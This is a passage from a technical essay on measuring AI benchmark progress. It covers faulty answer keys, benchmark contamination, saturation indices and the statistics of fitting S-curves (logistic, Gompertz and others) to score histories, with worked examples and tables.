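On Tiers 1–3, 43% of the problems had errors, so GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% corresponds to about 88% of the sound problems. An observer going by the raw score would have placed the benchmark at the midpoint of its S-curve when it was already close to the plateau.

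Smaller corrections can also change a record score. The change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two repairs from January 2026, one to a grading program and one to a problem statement. GPT-5.2 Pro answered both repaired items correctly. Each item is worth 2 percentage points on a 48-problem test, so the score could rise by up to 4 points with no change in the model. A public sample problem had an error in its statement. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but the answer key was for the intended question.

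### Scores above the supposed ceiling

If auditors put the error rate at e, a score above 1 − e means that the model matched the key on some of the faulty items. Even if it solved every sound item, it must have matched at least

q = (s − (1 − e))/e

On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Broken tasks make up 30% of the benchmark, which should cap scores at 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of them. If it solved only 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed 58% of the broken tasks.

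Some broken tasks raise scores because their tests check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The human engineers most often named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Leaving these tasks out of the error rate raises the ceiling to about 75% by the engineers' count or 77% by the agents', still below 80.3%.

A model that memorised the original solution in training can pass tests that nobody could pass from the description alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework used in the task, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

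If all 31 were among the 82 faulty tasks, then q was 38% for GPT-5.2, and its ceiling was about 90% rather than 84%. The ceiling can therefore differ between models and rise over time as new models learn more about the test's source material.

OpenAI also looked for memorisation more systematically by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly from a short snippet of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the original code, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's solution from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it. The examples are strong evidence of exposure, but they do not show how much of the record's rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months came from memory.

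A model can also pass a faulty item by learning the habits of the people who wrote it. Someone familiar with a project's naming style might guess the name get_annotation without seeing the solution. A model trained on many exam questions may learn the simplifications their authors usually make, and choose the expected answer where a careful expert would object. This raises the score without improving the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

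Finally, the auditors may have been too strict. Brand and Denain applied a harsh standard to get an upper bound on the number of invalid tasks. They classed one task as invalid because its description mentions a failure with negative hours while the tests also check negative minutes. A good programmer might well handle both. If auditors count many such tasks as impossible, models will exceed the ceiling without memorising answers.

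### Telling a ceiling from a tail of hard questions

A frontier curve that flattens at 85% could mean that the remaining questions are broken or that they are very hard. Results on individual questions are more informative for estimating the ceiling than the curve's shape alone.

If different models give the same answer to a question and it differs from the key, the key is probably wrong. If their answers are scattered, the question is more likely to be hard. Repeated attempts also help separate the two cases, because a model will occasionally solve a hard but sound problem, and better models will solve it more often. When the key is wrong, the success rate stays low as models improve. It may even fall, because weak models sometimes match the key by luck while strong ones reliably avoid the wrong answer. In item response theory, such a question has zero or negative discrimination.

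In FrontierMath, faulty problems can be mistaken for hard ones. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 analysis which found that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once and argued that fewer than 70% were within their reach. The later audit found faults in 42% of the problems, so a large share of those that seemed too hard may have been impossible to answer correctly.

Tier 4 probably had both issues. By the time of GPT-5.4 Pro's record, models had solved 20 of the 48 problems at least once. If none of those 20 was faulty, about 19 of the 28 unsolved problems were broken and the other nine were sound but hard. Models were also still solving new problems. GPT-5.4 Pro had just solved one, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint unknown to the problem's author, and the standard GPT-5.4 model solved another in ten further runs.

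The most reliable check is to repair the questions and test the models again. Each problem in the revised Tier 4 has now been solved by at least one AI model, which is good evidence that the ceiling is at or very near 100%. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems, and the one miss is more likely an error the model made in that run than a sign of a broken question.

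### Measuring whether the best models still differ

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if its top models have statistically similar scores close to the highest achievable level, and stagnant if the scores are similar but still far from that level. Telling the two apart requires knowing the ceiling. With models clustered around 50%, the original FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 would have looked stagnant, although those scores were near its ceiling of 57%.

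To measure how similar the top models are, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score s₁ with the fifth-best score s₅ and divide the gap by its estimated standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/√n)

Here n is the number of items. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. They count an index of at least 0.7 as high, which requires a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

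By this measure, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied had high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. The ordering of benchmarks is more reliable than these counts, because the formula divides by √n where the usual standard error divides by n. This treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. They chose this formula to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. The table shows the effect of this choice when the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best 91%.

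| Number of questions | Saturation index | Index with the usual standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 198 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

On the larger test, a 2-point gap is more than five ordinary standard errors, so the test still separates the models very well, yet it counts as highly saturated on the index. In the paper's check, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, when the index used the usual standard error, although the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92.

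The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Five models with scores between 20% and 22% on a 500-question test would get an index of 0.97. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and treat such a cluster as stagnation. They use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the index can't be used to determine whether faulty questions caused the plateau.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks. Of those more than five years old, 55% had a high index, compared with 43% of those released in the past two years, but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index under the formula. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but the study included so few private benchmarks (four in one version of the paper and eight in another)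 that it could easily have missed a real benefit.

The 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the other 20. They were also older, averaging 52 months compared with 31, so age may explain the difference.

Even so, faulty questions can make models harder to separate. Suppose two models solve 99.5% and 97% of the sound items on a 1,000-item test. If every item is sound, the gap between their scores is 4.3 standard errors, treating the scores as independent. If 8% of the items are faulty and neither model matches the answer key on them, the scores fall to 91.5% and 89.2%, and the gap shrinks to 1.7 standard errors, too small to be statistically significant. Comparing the models item by item recovers most of the lost precision, because both fail the same faulty items.

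## Fitting a curve to one benchmark's history

To fit an S-curve to a benchmark's history, an analyst chooses which scores to include, makes sure they are comparable, sets the floor and ceiling, and picks a function and a way to measure how well it fits. A typical history has fewer than a dozen record scores, so a single choice can move the fitted curve by several months.

### Choosing the points

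Most analysts fit the curve only to models that set a new record. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* when they predict scores directly from release dates. The result depends on which models someone tested. WeirdML, for example, has no score for o1-pro, which was too expensive to run, or for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which is no longer available. If either would have set a record, the best recorded score rises later than it should.

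Fitting the curve to all models uses more data, but it describes the average model rather than the best one. The average can fall while the best scores rise, because developers release more small, cheap models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit a curve that about 98% of models should fall below. Their method penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models without making its position depend on a single outlier. They plotted scores against training compute, but the method works equally well with dates. It needs a lot of data, because with 40 models, fewer than one should lie above the curve on average.

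For its 2026 study of whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI prepared each history in four ways:

- only models that set a record on release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- a daily series that rises in a straight line from one record to the next

The last version prevents a period with frequent releases from looking like a period of fast progress. The study's main conclusions were the same in all four. But a daily series contains no more information than the records behind it. If a record lasts 200 days, it becomes 200 identical points, and the usual formulas for uncertainty would treat each one as new evidence.

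Even without this duplication, record scores depend on one another, because each has to beat the last. *Statistics of records*, which deals with athletics, separates a record's progress into a systematic trend and chance. Even if all models are equally capable, the nth model tested has a 1/n probability of setting a record, so 20 such models would set 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6, records on average. A curve through record scores therefore tends to lie above the scores those models would get on a second run. Retesting each record-setter and using only the new results removes most of this bias.

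### Keeping the test conditions constant

A change in tools can move a score as much as a year of progress. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools, while the best public system built on the same model scored 62.2%. They therefore fitted one curve to results from their own simple setup and another that also included the best published results. By January 2026 the two curves were 33 points apart. The first measures models under constant conditions, while the second is closer to the real frontier but rises partly because of better tools.

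Better tools help some models more than others, so subtracting a fixed amount from scores does not correct for them. On WeirdML, letting two models explore the data with a coding agent before submitting their work raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 11.5 points and GPT-5.5's by only 3.3. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 88.3% with the agent, compared with a gap of 8.5 points without it.

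The fit also needs a consistent rule for thinking effort. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the ECI uses each model's highest score across effort settings, which suits a history of the best achievable results. If a model has scores on both the original and the revised FrontierMath, the ECI counts only the revised score. For a single history, it is safest to use one version throughout, even if that leaves fewer points.

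### Setting the floor and ceiling

Ideally, the floor and ceiling come from evidence outside the score history. Epoch AI's treatment of WeirdML is a good example because the benchmark's 17 tasks have different guessing rates and different limits. Before fitting, Epoch AI converted each raw accuracy into

p = max(0, (raw − guessing)/(maximum − guessing))

On the rescaled score, a model that only guesses gets 0, and one that reaches the task's maximum gets 1. In one task, models predict the results of beginners' chess games. Always predicting a win for white gives about 50% accuracy, and WeirdML describes scores above 80% as very hard to reach. In another task, models identify one of five shapes, so guessing gives 20%, and the best models score nearly 100%. If the maximums are 80% and 100%, a raw accuracy of 74% becomes 0.80 on the chess task but 0.68 on the shapes task.

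WeirdML sets its upper bound by taking the best score any model has reached on each of its 17 tasks and averaging them. This gives 92.3%, only 4 points above GPT-5.5's 88.3%. The bound can be too low, because a future model may beat a past record, as GPT-5.5 did on one task in the tests with coding agents. Each new record makes every earlier score on that task a smaller share of the maximum. The bound can also be too high for a typical run, because the best of many results is usually partly due to luck.

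Replacing negative values with 0 introduces a small upward bias. Suppose a model guesses on the chess task and scores 48% on one run and 52% on another. With a maximum of 80%, the converted scores are 0% and 6.7%, which average 3.3% even though the model has shown no skill. An analyst can avoid this by averaging the runs before converting them.

Researchers can find the ceiling of a question-and-answer test by auditing its answer key, but they may have to estimate it for open-ended tasks. Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 1 for every benchmark except RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which scores can exceed 1. For RE-Bench they used 1.67, the average of its developers' estimates of the highest achievable score on each task.

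### Choosing a function

The table compares six functions. In each formula, p is the share of the distance between floor and ceiling that the best model has covered by date t.

| Function | Formula | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | p = a + bt | Gains the same amount every year and passes 100% |
| Log-linear in the score | ln p = a + bt | Grows by the same factor every year and passes 100% |
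| Log-linear in the error rate | ln(1 − p) = a − bt | Loses the same fraction of the remaining error every year, with no slow start |
| Logistic | p = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0))) | Symmetric and steepest at 50% |
| Normal cumulative | p = Φ((t − t0)/w) | Symmetric and steepest at 50%, but flattens sooner at both ends |
| Gompertz | p = exp(−exp(−k(t − t0))) | Asymmetric and steepest at 37%, with a slow finish |

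The two log-linear models approximate opposite ends of the logistic curve, the first far below the midpoint and the second far above it.

The Gompertz curve rises quickly from its floor and approaches its ceiling slowly. Going from 80% to 95% takes 2.4 times as long as going from 5% to 20%, whereas the two take equally long on a logistic or normal curve. The Gompertz curve is therefore a natural choice for a benchmark with a long tail of hard questions. Its reversed form, 1 − exp(−exp(k(t − t0))), starts slowly and finishes quickly.

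The meaning of the rate k depends on the formula, so rates from different functions are not comparable. In *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models* (2023), curves fitted to the same data from one reef implied timescales of 712 days (Gompertz), 400 days (logistic) and 259 days (Richards, which has an extra parameter for asymmetry). For benchmarks, it is better to compare the dates at which the fitted curves reach a given score.

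Goodness of fit is often a poor guide to which function is right. When Ho and colleagues compared the logistic with a cut-off straight line, the line had a marginally better R², but the logistic had a better AIC, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The comparison in *EdgeBench* was more useful for ruling out a straight line in the logarithm of working time than for choosing among S-curves.

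### A fit by hand

Suppose a test has a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, and the best score was 20% at year 0 and 60% at year 1. A straight line through these points gains 40 points a year, so it reaches 80% after 1.5 years and 95% after about 1.9. An exponential curve triples the score every year, so it reaches 80% after ln 4/ln 3 years, or about 1.3.

For the logistic, it is easiest to work with odds, which grow by the same factor every year. A score of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A score of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the odds grow sixfold in a year. At 80% the odds are 4, which is 16 times the starting value. Reaching them takes

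ln 16/ln 6 ≈ 1.5 years

The rate k is ln 6, or about 1.8 per year. At a score of 95%, the odds are 19, which is 76 times the starting value, so reaching that score takes ln 76/ln 6, or about 2.4 years.

Now suppose 10% of the questions are broken, so the ceiling is 90%. The odds are then the ratio of the score to its distance from 90%. They start at 20 to 70 and reach 60 to 30 a year later, a sevenfold rise. At a score of 80% they are 80 to 10, or 28 times the starting value. The logistic reaches 80% after ln 28/ln 7, or about 1.7 years, and never reaches 95%. The table gives the results for all six functions, in years from the first score.

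| Function | 80%, with ceiling at 100% | 95%, with ceiling at 100% | 80%, with ceiling at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-linear in the score | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Straight line | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Normal cumulative | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Logistic | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Gompertz | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Log-linear in the error rate | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

All six curves pass exactly through both scores. They reach 80% at similar dates, but the slowest takes almost three times as long as the fastest to reach 95%. The lower ceiling doesn't affect the straight line or the exponential, because neither formula contains a ceiling.

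### Measuring the misfit

With more than two scores, no simple curve will pass through all of them, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing the best fit.

**Least squares on the scores** minimises the sum of the squared gaps between actual and fitted scores. It can use scores of 0% and 100% without adjustment, and it counts a 2-point miss equally anywhere on the scale. Actual scores vary less near the ends of the scale, so the method gives too little weight to those more accurate measurements.

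**A straight line on the logits** is easy to fit, but small errors near the ceiling can dominate the fit, because the difference between 97% and 99% is 14 times as large in logits as the difference between 50% and 52%. Scores of 0% and 100% have infinite logits, so the analyst has to drop them or replace them with less extreme values.

**A binomial likelihood** treats a score as the number of correct answers out of n and finds the curve that makes the observed counts most probable. It handles 0% and 100% correctly because a weak model can easily get every question wrong by chance. But it allows only for chance in individual answers. On a test with 14,000 questions, the standard error at 50% is 0.4 points. Models can easily fall 3 points above or below a smooth curve, because developers release them irregularly and some are unusually good at the tested skill. Under the binomial, such a gap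 would be nearly impossible, so the estimated range for the curve would be far too narrow.

**A beta likelihood** solves this by estimating the amount of scatter from the data. Epoch AI uses one for the ECI, in which the scatter shrinks towards both ends of the scale. If the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, it is 4.4 points at 95% and 2 points at 99%. A beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes scores of 0% to 0.1% and scores of 100% to 99.9%.

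A single zero is enough to show the difference. Suppose that the best model scored 0% a year before the 20% in the example above. The logistic through the other two scores would put it at 4%, and a model with a 4% chance on each of 50 questions gets them all wrong about one time in eight. The zero is therefore unsurprising, but it affects the fitted logistic as follows:

| Method | Treatment of the 0% score | Rate k per year | Years from the 20% score to 80% |
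| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares on scores | Kept | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Binomial | Kept | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Beta, with a scatter of 10 points at 50% | Changed to 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Line on logits | Changed to 1% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Line on logits | Changed to 0.1% | 3.7 | 1.1 |

Fitting a line to the logits either doubles the estimated rate or leaves it much closer to the original 1.8, depending on which arbitrary value replaces a score of zero. For a short history with scores near the floor or ceiling, a beta likelihood is the best of these options, and least squares on the scores is a reasonable substitute.

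The scale on which errors are measured can also change the apparent shape of a trend. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models from METR's data. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, before the newest models in the data were released, which suggested that growth had begun to slow. Kwa and colleagues had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon and found no sign of levelling off. Ge and colleagues instead minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself. On that scale, missing a two-hour horizon by 25% counts 14,400 times as much as missing a one-minute horizon by 25%, so the last few models largely determine the curve. Their logistic had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but they point out that the two fits minimise different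 quantities and are not directly comparable.

### Why eight points are too few for four parameters

Eight scores are enough to calculate a logistic curve's floor, ceiling, midpoint and rate, but different combinations of these values can fit almost equally well. In the worked example, for any ceiling above 60%, there is a logistic curve that passes exactly through both scores.

A third score at year 2 may not help much. The logistic with a ceiling of 90% predicts 84%, and the Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100% predicts 85%. On most benchmarks, that difference is too small to measure with a single run. At year 3, the predictions are 89% and 95%. Until then, an analyst cannot tell whether the curve is bending because of broken questions or because of a tail of hard ones.

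Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early points on an S-curve contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling, while late points do the reverse. When they mapped the fitting error for a slightly noisy S-curve, a vast range of ceilings and midpoints fit the early data. With more data, the good fits narrowed to a long band of combinations in which a higher ceiling went with a later midpoint. A clear best fit emerged only once the data covered enough of the curve.

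Fitting software will usually still return an answer. Krakauer's Gompertz fit to HumanEval, for instance, put the ceiling at 104%, which no model can reach. Sometimes the software returns no estimate. In *Aging, Maturation and Growth of Sauropodomorph Dinosaurs as Deduced from Growth Curves*, attempts to fit a Gompertz curve to each animal's growth record gave either no estimates or biologically unrealistic ones.

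The ordinary AIC, a measure meant to guard against overfitting, is too lenient on short histories. The standard small-sample correction adds 2m(m + 1)/(n − m − 1), where n is the number of points and m is the number of parameters, counting the noise level as one. With eight points, it adds 30 for a four-parameter curve and 6 for a straight line. The S-curve therefore has to beat the line by more than 24 on the ordinary AIC, where analysts often treat a lead of 10 as decisive. Kwa and colleagues avoided the problem by using only two parameters, because they had 12 frontier models and thought anything more complicated would probably overfit.

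If outside evidence sets the floor and ceiling, the logistic has only two parameters left to fit, and six of the eight points remain to test its shape. Zhang and colleagues use a looser version that estimates both limits but keeps them between 0% and 100%. This rules out impossible ceilings without an audit.

Sandberg and colleagues warn that restricting the choice of curves can produce "spurious certainty". If the analyst fixes the ceiling at 100% and the true value is 90%, the fit will look precise but be wrong. The analyst can avoid this by repeating the fit with every plausible ceiling. In the worked example, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 90% delays the date when the curve reaches 80% by two months, and the date when it reaches 85% by more than four.

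### Checking the residuals and stating the uncertainty

The residuals are the gaps between the actual scores and the fitted curve. If the function is right, they should change sign irregularly over time. A straight line fitted to a complete S-curve instead leaves scores above the line at first, then below, then above, and finally below again. Several residuals of the same sign at the end of the history are especially worrying, because the ceiling may be wrong or the pace may have changed.

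Formal tests add little when there are so few points. Even with far more data, Ho and colleagues got conflicting results when they tested whether their residuals were normally distributed. One test found no evidence against normality, and three rejected it.

A common way to estimate the uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws new datasets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and refits the curve to each. Pimpale and colleagues drew 10,000 samples to get a range of dates for each target score. WeirdML's 95% intervals also come from a bootstrap, but it resamples the repeated runs of one model, typically five per task, so the intervals show how precisely the benchmark measured that model, not how well a curve describes the history.

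Bootstrapping eight record scores directly does not work well. Each record is missing from about a third of the samples, and samples without the latest one lose most of their information about the ceiling. Resampling all the tested models and recomputing the records each time is better, because it also captures the luck involved in setting a record.

Bootstrapping a single function doesn't account for the possibility that the function is wrong. Epoch AI's acceleration study addressed this by dropping one observation at a time and checking whether a different curve then predicted best. It kept every curve that beat the best overall curve in at least 5% of these trials. For daily data, it dropped blocks of consecutive days because removing a single day changes almost nothing.

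A careful report therefore gives the range of results across functions and ceilings, as well as the statistical interval for each fit. In the worked example, the three S-curves reach 95% after 2.3 to 3.0 years if the ceiling is 100%, and never reach it if the ceiling is 90%.

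## How often recorded histories are S-shaped

One good fit does not show how common S-shaped histories are. The broader evidence is one large survey of older benchmarks, a few curves fitted directly to recent ones, and several comparisons of curve shapes plotted against a variable other than time. None of these sources gives a count of histories that form a complete S-curve.

### A survey of 1,079 trajectories

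Ott and colleagues sorted histories of record scores on vision and language benchmarks by shape. They used only histories with at least five records spread over at least a year, which left 654 of their 3,765 benchmarks. Some benchmarks have several metrics, each with its own history, so the survey covers 1,079 histories.

To give all the trajectories the same length and height, they first filled in a value for every day by repeating the latest record, rescaled the scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, and stretched the result to a common time axis of about 1,200 steps. They then grouped the curves with a self-organising map, a simple neural network that starts with a few random template curves. In each round, the network picks a trajectory and moves the closest template slightly towards it. After 50,000 rounds, each trajectory is grouped with the template it most resembles.

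Of the 1,079 trajectories, 460 (43%) grew continuously, 378 (35%) made early gains and then stagnated, and 241 (22%) stagnated first and then rose in a burst.

Ott and colleagues had no separate group for S-curves. To illustrate their three patterns, they also looked for the trajectories closest to three ideal curves: a straight line, a curve that shoots up and levels off, and its mirror image, which stays flat and then shoots up. A logistic curve that runs from 2% to 98%, scaled in the same way, differs from the straight line by about 10 points on average and from each of the other two by more than 50. They would therefore probably have counted a complete, symmetric S-curve as continuous growth. An S-curve with a long plateau would have looked more like early gains followed by stagnation.

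The scaling also removes the information needed to recognise when a history covers only part of an S-curve. After scaling, a benchmark that went from 25% to 95% and one that went from 88% to 91% both run from 0 to 1. Ott and colleagues would have preferred to measure each score against a known floor and ceiling, but nobody had worked these out for the vast majority of benchmarks.

The table shows how much this matters. All three rows come from the same logistic curve, with a floor of zero, a ceiling of 100% and a rate of 1 per year. Each row has five yearly records and starts at a different point on the curve.

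| Part of the curve on record | Actual scores | Scores after scaling | Most similar group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 1%, 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% | 0, 0.04, 0.16, 0.43, 1 | Stagnation, then a burst |
| Middle | 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% | 0, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 1 | Continuous growth |
| Late | 73%, 88%, 95%, 98%, 99% | 0, 0.57, 0.84, 0.96, 1 | Early gains, then stagnation |

The histories in the survey's three groups could therefore all be pieces of S-curves, but the same groups would also appear if some benchmarks progressed in a straight line, some lost researchers' interest and others had to wait for a breakthrough. Ott and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They concluded that gains on specific tasks usually follow no clearly identifiable pattern and are prone to unforeseen bursts.

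Missing data may have exaggerated the bursts, because a gradual rise looks like a few large jumps when intermediate records are missing. The results came from Papers With Code, a public repository of benchmark scores. To estimate how complete it was, Ott and colleagues took 20 benchmark datasets and read a random sample of 365 papers that cited them. Fourteen contained a record score that belonged in the repository, which implies about 291 such papers in total. The repository had results from 95, or about a third, but because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths.

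The survey is also old. Its scores run from 2008 to mid-2021 (the paper dates the data export to July 2022), and GPT-4 was not released until March 2023. At the time, researchers usually trained a separate model for each benchmark, so a record depended heavily on how many people were working on that test. Today one general model can set records on dozens of tests on the day of its release. The steady growth in general capability that would produce an S-curve describes the present better than the years the survey covers.

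### Five fitted frontier curves

Krakauer fitted three functions to the frontier curves of five more recent benchmarks: a four-parameter logistic, a four-parameter Gompertz curve and a straight line. To choose between them, Krakauer used the AIC (Akaike information criterion), which for a least-squares fit is

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2m

where n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the points and the curve, and m is the number of parameters. Lower values are better, and only the differences between functions matter. If one function's AIC is higher than another's by d, its relative support is exp(−d/2). A difference of 1 leaves the weaker function with 61% of the support of the stronger one, while a difference of 10 leaves it with less than 1%.

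The first three columns of AIC values below are Krakauer's. The last two add the small-sample correction, counting the noise level as a parameter, so m is 5 for the S-curves and 3 for the line.

| Benchmark | Points | Logistic | Gompertz | Line | Better S-curve, corrected | Line, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 85.9 | 35.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 59.3 | 47.5 |
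| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 63.5 | 40.8 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 49.7 | 41.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 46.7 | 35.6 |

By the ordinary AIC, the logistic fits best for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, the straight line for GSM8K and MATH, and the Gompertz curve for HumanEval, though with an impossible ceiling of 104%. Three of these results are nearly ties. The best curve beats the line by only 1.1 on MMLU and 2.3 on HumanEval, and the line beats the logistic by only 0.8 on GSM8K. The only clear results are the logistic curve for GPQA Diamond and the straight line for MATH.

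After the correction, the line does better than the logistic on all five benchmarks. For GPQA Diamond, the clearest S-curve in the set, this result depends on counting the noise level as a parameter. Without it, m falls to 4 for the logistic and 2 for the line, and the logistic again does better on GPQA Diamond, by 2.0 points. The line still does better on the other four.

This does not mean that the histories are straight. On MMLU, the line wins because the correction adds 60 points to each S-curve. The correction is this large because fitting five parameters to only seven scores leaves almost no data to test the fit.

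The comparison would be fairer if the floor and ceiling were set from outside evidence, because the logistic would then receive the same correction as the line. Its ordinary AIC would fall by up to 4, or by less if the outside limits fitted the data worse than Krakauer's did. The logistic could then lead the line by as much as 17 on GPQA Diamond and about 5 on MMLU, and could even lead by about 3 on GSM8K.

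The MATH result is harder to interpret. A logistic curve with no restrictions on its floor and ceiling can be almost perfectly straight if the two limits are very far apart. It should therefore fit at least as well as a line, and its AIC should be at most 4 points higher, the penalty for its two extra parameters. The actual gap is 7.5 points. Either Krakauer restricted the limits to realistic values, in which case the result is evidence against an S-curve, or the software failed to find the best-fitting logistic curve.

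The choice of models can also affect the shape of the curve. Krakauer's 39 models come from seven organisations, and the list of sources does not include Google's Minerva. Adding Minerva's score would put a large early jump into the curve that looks straightest.

Even the GPQA Diamond result is mainly evidence for the top half of an S. The best score climbed steeply in 2024 and then levelled off, so a straight line fits it poorly. Eight data points are probably too few to show whether the rise began slowly, since the logistic and Gompertz curves fit them almost equally well despite starting and finishing differently.

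### Score against capability

A much larger dataset is available for scores plotted against capability instead of time. Ho and colleagues fitted their 1,324 scores twice, once with a logistic function and once with a line clipped at 0% and 100%. Both versions had 253 parameters, so neither was more flexible.

| Function | R² | Mean squared error | AIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 0.864 | 0.0098 | −6,490 |
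| Clipped line | 0.868 | 0.0095 | −6,472 |

The errors correspond to a typical miss of 9.9 percentage points for the logistic and 9.7 for the clipped line. The logistic has the better AIC by 18, which would normally be decisive. But the two models have the same number of parameters, and the line has the smaller error. The columns probably measure different things. Ho and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation, fitting the model to nine tenths of the scores and predicting the rest, ten times over. The AIC values imply an error only about half as large as the one in the table, so they probably describe the fit to all the data, while R² and the squared error describe predictions of held-out scores.

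The near tie makes sense because a well-chosen clipped line stays within 8 points of a logistic curve, which is less than the typical error. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy to show which curve fits best, and that any function that is roughly straight in the middle will do. It cites chess ratings as a case where the ends did distinguish the curves. Rating systems switched from a normal to a logistic curve because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted.

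If capability grows steadily, a logistic curve and a clipped line both produce a flat start, a rise and a plateau, though the clipped line has sharp corners. The tie between them therefore doesn't undermine the claim that score histories have these three phases. But the data do not support the more specific claim that the rise is logistic, and so begins and ends gradually.

Epoch AI now applies the logistic curve to 59 benchmarks and 264 models in its capabilities index. Epoch AI assumes the S-shape when it builds the index, so the index is not evidence for that shape. It also includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which favours the middle of the curve.

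### Newer comparisons

The best recent test of curve shape on individual benchmarks, by Zhang and colleagues, again plots scores against training compute. For each of six benchmarks, they compared four candidates for the curve that 98% of models should fall below: a logistic-type curve, a constant, a series of steps, and a flexible spline that can bend in several places and includes the logistic as a special case. Three times, they fitted each candidate to the models of one period and checked it against those of the next.

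The spline did not predict better than the logistic, as it should have if the real curves had an unusual shape. On the later models, the share falling below the curve missed its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points for the logistic, 2.4 for the spline, 2.8 for the step function and 3.6 for the constant. On the other measure, which penalises the size of each miss, the logistic and the spline were practically equal, and the step function was only about 1% worse. This is good evidence that nothing more complicated than an S is needed, but the test is not very sensitive, since even a crude step function did nearly as well.

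It also shows why scores that follow a curve as training compute grows need not follow the same curve over time. On four of the six benchmarks, the curve from one period still held in the next. On a set of hard MATH problems, however, the whole curve moved up, so models scored higher than earlier ones with the same training compute. The best MATH score therefore rose over time both because compute grew and because the curve moved up, and together these could produce almost any rising shape.

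Most comparisons that do use time have concerned measures without a fixed maximum. Ge and colleagues compared their logistic with Kwa and colleagues' exponential on METR's time horizon, which has no equivalent of 100%. They call the comparison not rigorous because their model has more parameters. They also built in the assumption that progress plateaus unless there is a major breakthrough. On Epoch AI's WeirdML index, a straight line predicted best, but it was compared mainly with accelerating trends, so that was not a test for an S-curve either.

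### Histories cut off at both ends

An S-curve is hard to recognise without its ends. Between 20% and 80%, a logistic curve stays within 2 percentage points of the straight line that joins those two scores. On a test with 198 questions, chance alone produces errors larger than that. If the record runs from 5% to 95%, the largest gap is 9 points, which a careful analyst could detect. Scores below about 10% and above about 90% of the distance between floor and ceiling are therefore the most useful for identifying an S-curve, but they are also the most often missing.

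The start of the curve is missing because designers aim for a difficulty that separates current models or those expected soon. A benchmark on which every model scores zero cannot rank them. MMLU and SWE-bench Verified, for example, both lack the early part of the curve. Older models could supply the missing scores, but evaluators seldom run them, and some are no longer available.

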